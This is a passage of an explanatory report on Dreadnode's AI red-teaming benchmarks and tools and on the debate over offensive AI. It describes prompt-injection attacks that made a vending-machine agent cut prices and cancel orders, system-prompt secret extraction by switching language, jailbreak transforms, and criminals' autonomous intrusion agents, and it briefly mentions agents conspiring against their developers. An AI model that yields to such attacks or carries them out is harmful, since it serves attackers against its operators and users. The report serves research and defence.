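For other models, the effect of formatting errors is less clear. An error usually used up a step but didn't end the run, since the model could try again. Gemini 2.0 Flash made formatting errors in three-quarters of its runs and still solved 27 challenges, while Llama 3.3 made them in fewer than a fifth and solved none. Across the 12 models, the correlation between formatting errors and overall success is about −0.55, so models with more errors tended to do worse, but there were many exceptions.

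Dawson and colleagues estimate that every 10% reduction in these errors is associated with 12.3% more successful flag submissions. Fixing the errors might not produce that gain, because a model that is better at writing tags may also be better at everything else. Dreadnode could test this by rerunning the weaker models with a harness that repairs malformed tags. The team calls its current harness a baseline and does not claim that it achieves each model's best performance.

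The platform also limits request rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit these limits in 38.1% of its runs and Claude in 16.4%. The limits make the test more realistic, since real targets have them too, but they also mean the scores partly reflect how well a model paces its requests.

### Newer models and newer tests

No AIRTBench scores for models released after spring 2025 appear to be public. Dreadnode last updated the data set on 17 June 2025. When Dheekonda and colleagues cited the benchmark almost a year later, they still gave 61% as the top result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the AIRTBench paper in its references.

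Models have since become much better at hacking in general. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites a February 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges. By July, companies were building tougher tests of offensive skill, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Unlike AIRTBench, these evaluations mostly cover attacks on ordinary computer systems rather than on AI.

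OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model built to attack other AI models. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defending models, rewarding it for successful attacks such as prompt injections and rewarding the defenders for resisting them while finishing their tasks. OpenAI then gave GPT-Red and human red-teamers the same set of new scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

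OpenAI also set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent, the same basic approach Landers and Pearce had used against Proofpoint's filter in 2019. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

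AIRTBench tested off-the-shelf, general-purpose models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a specialised attacker, with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, and keeps it for internal use. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) presents PIMiner, a system meant to narrow the gap between such trained attackers and methods that search for a working attack and need less computing power.

In a newer test, Dreadnode used its AI red-teaming agent to attack Llama 4 Scout, one of the attacking models in AIRTBench. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%, but count only 401 attacks, or 59.5%, as full jailbreaks. The 85% seems to come from dividing 573 "findings" by the 674 attacks. Of those findings, 152 were of low severity, and the totals add up only if the target refused in all 152 cases. The 59.5% is therefore the better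 figure to quote, though it also depends on an automated judge, Kimi K2, which wrote the attacks as well.

A test from November 2026 is closer to the three challenges about hidden instructions that were so hard for the AIRTBench models. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the instructions of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash obtained the code from 296 of them. More than half of the successful attacks, counting four extra models, involved switching to another language, most often French. But a researcher steered the agent throughout, and the targets included many small and niche models. The result is better evidence of how many models leak secrets than of what an agent can do alone.

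Defences have improved as well, at least at the leading companies. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Many of Crucible's targets run on models from 2023, so a high AIRTBench score would not show that a model could break into a current product.

The 2025 scores are therefore out of date as a measure of what models can do. Current models would very probably solve more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 43 challenges, and might solve most of the prompt-injection ones reliably. It is harder to guess how they would do on the 24 that no model solved in 2025. Dreadnode could find out fairly cheaply by rerunning the benchmark, since Claude's 700 runs cost about $4,700 and the code is public. It would need to use the original challenges, because it made some harder in May 2025, and it could also cut off general internet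 access.

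## Tools for building hacking agents and the public case for them

Alongside Crucible, Dreadnode built software that lets people make their own hacking agents. It began with Rigging, a free Python library whose repository dates from 29 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Lightweight LLM Interaction Framework*. It followed Rigging with two commercial products, Strikes for training and testing hacking agents and Spyglass for attacking AI systems. The founders described the two products to Decibel as hacking "with" AI and hacking "on" AI.

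### Rigging

Rigging gives developers ready-made parts for building a harness. According to *Flexible LLM library for code and agents*, its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, Rigging connects to a wide range of models and lets developers store each choice of model and settings as a short line of text. It also lets models use tools when their own interfaces don't support tool use, and records what happened in each run.

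Its most useful function for agents may be turning free text into data that a program can check. Dreadnode's *LLM Interaction Framework*, the page for an early version, gives an example in which a program asks GPT-4 to name three famous authors between a pair of tags and keeps asking until the reply fits the format. Badly written tags spoiled many of the AIRTBench runs.

None of this is specific to hacking. Ads Dawson, the AIRTBench study's lead author, explains how to build a simple Rigging agent for Crucible challenges in *Leveraging agents, crafting exploits, and mining the hidden gems of AI security*. He also uses the library to tidy up the descriptions of his code changes.

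It is unclear which parts of these tools Landers wrote. Dreadnode credits the company as a whole with building and maintaining Rigging, and doesn't name individual developers in its descriptions of Strikes and Spyglass.

### Strikes and Spyglass

In *Strikes*, written while the product was open only to "trusted partners", Dreadnode says the ultimate goal is to equip a red team with "an army of reliable and highly capable ..." that need little human involvement. A "strike" is a practice environment with its own rules, scoring and computers. It can be a small test of one skill or a full imitation of a company network. In one type, the agent has to break into a local network and retrieve flags. In another, it has to search websites, files and code for sensitive data.

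The developer packages an agent in a container, and Strikes runs a separate copy on each objective in parallel. The agents submit results in a partly fixed format, and the system scores them and stores them as labelled data for improving the next version. In some environments the agent sees its score, while in others only the developer does, because a real intruder gets no such feedback.

Dreadnode also publishes a software kit for Strikes. Developers use it to define an agent's tools, limit its steps, log its actions and write scorers, which check whether it succeeded. A scorer can easily reward the wrong thing. One teaching example passes any answer that contains "vulnerability" and not "error", so an agent that reported "no vulnerability found" would pass, although the example also uses a language model to grade the answer for thoroughness.

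Spyglass, by contrast, was a tool for attacking AI systems. The user chose a target model and a data set of hostile inputs, and scorers evaluated the model's replies. Dreadnode marketed it to teams that wanted to test with their own data and found existing scanners too narrow or impossible to extend.

### The platform in 2026

Dreadnode now calls the job that Spyglass did AI Red Teaming, and an agent does much of the work. Dheekonda and colleagues, including Landers, explain that the agent writes a program for each attack. The program sends a request to the target, scores the reply from 0 to 1 and uses the score to write a better request. "Transforms" change the form of a request, for example by translating it, because most safety training concentrates on ordinary English. The same loop works against an image classifier, but the program alters pixels instead of words.

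In May 2026 the catalogue had more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. By late October Dreadnode was advertising more than 100 attacks, 600 transforms and 140 scorers. In its release notes for 22 October, Dreadnode calls the figure of 600 transforms accurate, but a few lines later it gives a corrected total of 429. The two figures may refer to different catalogues. Size is a poor guide to quality, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

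The October notes also describe several scoring faults that Dreadnode had fixed. One made every trial of certain attacks on agents fail to connect, and the platform reported this as a 0% attack success rate, so a customer could easily have thought the target had resisted the attacks. Another caused the platform to record critical findings when the target only talked about doing something harmful. The platform now requires evidence that the target used a privileged tool. Dreadnode has also added a scorer that checks for a specific tool call without using an AI judge, which should be more reliable where it applies.

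The platform also has tools for attacking ordinary computer systems. One package gives an agent standard tools for exploring Windows networks and cracking passwords, and another takes compiled programs apart to look for flaws and hidden keys. Since September, users of the web chat have been able to approve or reject actions that a policy holds for review. Unattended runs stop after 100 steps by default. These controls depart somewhat from the original aim of minimal human interaction, though customers decide how strictly to apply them.

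### Landers's workshop and interviews

AI Security Forum's *Vegas Forum Schedule* (2025) lists "Building Offensive Cyber Agents", a one-hour workshop by Landers on 7 August 2025. Its premise was that everyone wants to build such agents but lacks the components to turn a prototype into a working product. Participants needed only a laptop with Python and would learn to use Dreadnode's open-source frameworks on real offensive tasks. Landers had done the same kind of teaching with Dark Side Ops.

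Pearce spoke at the forum an hour earlier about what AI models could already do in areas such as network attacks and the analysis of compiled programs. In his abstract, he calls the technology "multi-use at its core" and says it benefits all sides.

Landers has made few public statements on the wider questions. NetSPI lists an appearance at a SANS forum on the risks and benefits of AI and ChatGPT. In Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Interview Series*, he talks with Hyrum Anderson, the company's chief technology officer, about defending AI systems from an attacker's perspective, but the accompanying summary does not quote him. The guests on Craig's *The Frontlines of Offensive AI Security*, a podcast episode about Dreadnode, are Pearce and his colleague Brad Palm.

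### AI security and AI safety

AI security means protecting AI systems, and anything connected to them, from people who try to steal from them, break them or repurpose them. AI safety means preventing AI systems from doing harm, whether or not anyone is attacking them. The two disciplines are separate but overlap. For example, a jailbreak is an attack, but the harm it causes may be a dangerous answer rather than a stolen password.

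Landers does not seem to have published his own view of the distinction between security and safety. The closest substitute is a classification in the paper he wrote with Dheekonda and Pearce. Its security category includes leaked credentials, leaked hidden instructions, misuse of tools, supply-chain attacks and "alignment integrity". Its safety category includes harmful content, bias, the extraction of personal data and several ways around a model's refusals or content rules. Some of these placements are debatable. Many security teams would treat the theft of personal data as a security problem, while alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, is usually a safety topic.

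Most of Landers's AI work concerns security rather than safety. Proof Pudding, the Crucible studies and AIRTBench all test whether an attacker can reach a goal. One partial exception is the DEF CON contest hosted on Crucible, which tested a model's guardrails. Another is the 2026 paper's attacks on Llama 4 Scout, which tried to elicit harmful and biased content, a category the paper lists under safety.

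Even those tests assume an attacker, so they can show what a determined person could get out of a model, but not how often ordinary users receive a harmful answer or what the model would do if it had aims of its own. During Landers's workshop, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had a talk in another room on AI agents that might conspire against their developers. In his abstract in the AI Security Forum schedule, he calls this problem structurally different from today's most important security problems.

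### The argument for building offensive AI

The fullest public case for Dreadnode's work is the founders' joint interview with Decibel, which published it to announce its investment and so had an interest in making the company look good.

They argue that AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use the same technology for good or bad ends, and that others will develop its offensive uses anyway, which was the founders' reason for starting Dreadnode. They say attack and defence will both become autonomous, so well-meaning people need these capabilities. They also argue that understanding an attack sooner means detecting and responding to it sooner, which the security industry sums up as "offense drives defense".

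Few would dispute the first step, but the founders' example oversimplifies it. They compare AI with the Win32 API, the set of functions through which programs use Windows, and point out that hospital software and ransomware both use that API. The comparison suits Rigging, a general library, but it fits an agent trained to break into networks less well, because someone has already done much of the work of turning the general technology into an attack.

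The forecast in the second step has held up well. Hadrian's *The AI offensive security boom* (2026) counts 70 open-source AI tools for penetration testing as of March 2026, up from fewer than five before GPT-4's release in 2023. Hadrian is a security vendor with a reason to emphasise the trend, but events since then support the same conclusion.

The best-known of the newer tools is ARTEX, which can use any large language model to automate an intrusion from first scan to data theft. Its developer released it as open-source software in the summer of 2026, and criminals and state hackers were using it by August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. The FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed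 the data of about 67,000 people, and a compromise at a backup service that led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts.

Li denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and took the code down in October, but copies and a commercial version remained. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of them first seen after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and red teams rather than attackers, but people clearly kept using ARTEX after Li withdrew the code.

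The founders were therefore right that others would build such tools, but that does not show that one more tool does no harm. Any developer can make the same argument, including one whose software criminals go on to use. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and the balance between cyber attack and defence, concludes that the net advantage "is not predetermined" and depends partly on decisions about research, development and deployment. If so, developers are responsible for how they release a tool, whatever their competitors do. Dreadnode first offered Strikes and Spyglass only to selected partners, while anyone can download Rigging and the software kit.

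### How autonomous attacks have become

The founders predicted that AI agents would soon run a whole attack, from setting up a phishing site to gaining higher privileges inside a network. Part of this has happened. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator. The attacker had built them from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions, so keeping specialised products like Strikes off the market would probably not have prevented the attack.

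According to ThreatRoundup, however, the FBI found in a notice of 5 December 2026 that humans choose the targets and supervise the tools, which add speed and scale.

The most skilled criminals also seem less interested than the headlines suggest. BushidoToken (2026), in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, a threat analyst who tracks ransomware daily, finds smaller gangs experimenting with agents while leading groups such as Akira and Qilin are largely absent from the trend. He gives several reasons:

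- The leading groups attack companies with round-the-clock security teams, where a noisy or erratic agent could get them caught.
- They usually buy access to a network from other criminals, whereas tools like ARTEX are best at getting in. The agents are less useful for the work that follows on Windows networks and company servers.
- Commercial AI services can log their commands and close their accounts. Running a capable model privately takes expensive hardware, which is hard for Russian-speaking groups to import.

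Cost looks like the weakest of these objections. In the two exceptions he found among established groups, affiliates spent about $4,500 and $23,900 on AI services, far less than the seven-figure ransoms he mentions. The need for stealth is a better explanation, but it could quickly weaken as the agents improve.

BushidoToken relies mainly on published incident reports, and he acknowledges that these would miss a gang that used a private model to write scripts or sort stolen documents. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, assumes that every attacker now uses AI in some way. Both can be right, since asking a model for help is different from letting it run the intrusion. For now, agents probably help less skilled attackers the most, because those attackers could not have run a complex intrusion before.

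### Does offence drive defence?

The case for publishing tools depends most on the last step of the founders' argument, which is also the hardest to test. Finding a flaw helps a defender only if someone then fixes it or blocks the attack.

*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from spring 2026, explains why finding software flaws has become so easy. One agent searches a program's code for possible flaws. A second checks whether an attacker could reach them, a third tries to trigger them, and a fourth turns the resulting crashes into working attacks. Models produced many false bug reports in 2025, but agents can now test suspected flaws themselves, so developers receive large numbers of accurate reports.

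A project's own developers could use the first three agents just as well as an attacker. But the attacker then needs only one flaw they can exploit, while the developers have to fix all the serious ones without breaking anything and get users to install the update. The post concludes that agents currently give attackers the advantage, though its author hopes that code will improve as projects adopt these tools and that researchers will find ways to automate the fixes.

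Even if AI helps defenders more than attackers overall, it may not help the defenders who need it most. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that small organisations, volunteer developers and local governments may lack the tools and staff to benefit. An attacker can try one method on thousands of weak targets, but each target has to defend its own untidy mix of systems. Dreadnode's customers are companies and governments, which are more likely to have security staff.

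As with sRDI, the reply is that defenders need attackers' methods to test against. NVIDIA bases this argument for agents on a joint test with the security company CrowdStrike, in which attacking and defending agents faced each other in an isolated copy of a computer network. In a controlled attack, the defending team knows exactly what the attacker did, so it can see what its agents missed, correct them and test again. Both companies sell products in this area, but the reasoning is sound, and it applies to any organisation that ARTEX users might attack.

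This argument supports testing, but not necessarily publishing every tool. A company can hire a red team or use a product with restricted access without the attacking agent being made public. But openly released tools are free, outsiders can inspect their code, and they reach some small organisations that could not afford a commercial product.

Dreadnode has also begun to work on defence. ThreatCluster's *New Open Source Tools Enhance AI Defense Against Cyber Threats* describes two free Dreadnode tools. DreadGOAD builds realistic Windows networks for practice, and Ares measures attacking and defending agents as they compete. According to the summary, defending agents have historically lagged behind attacking ones. So offence has not automatically produced equally good defence, even in Dreadnode's own field. The company could strengthen its case by publishing how many of the flaws its agents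 find in customers' systems get fixed, and how long the repairs take.
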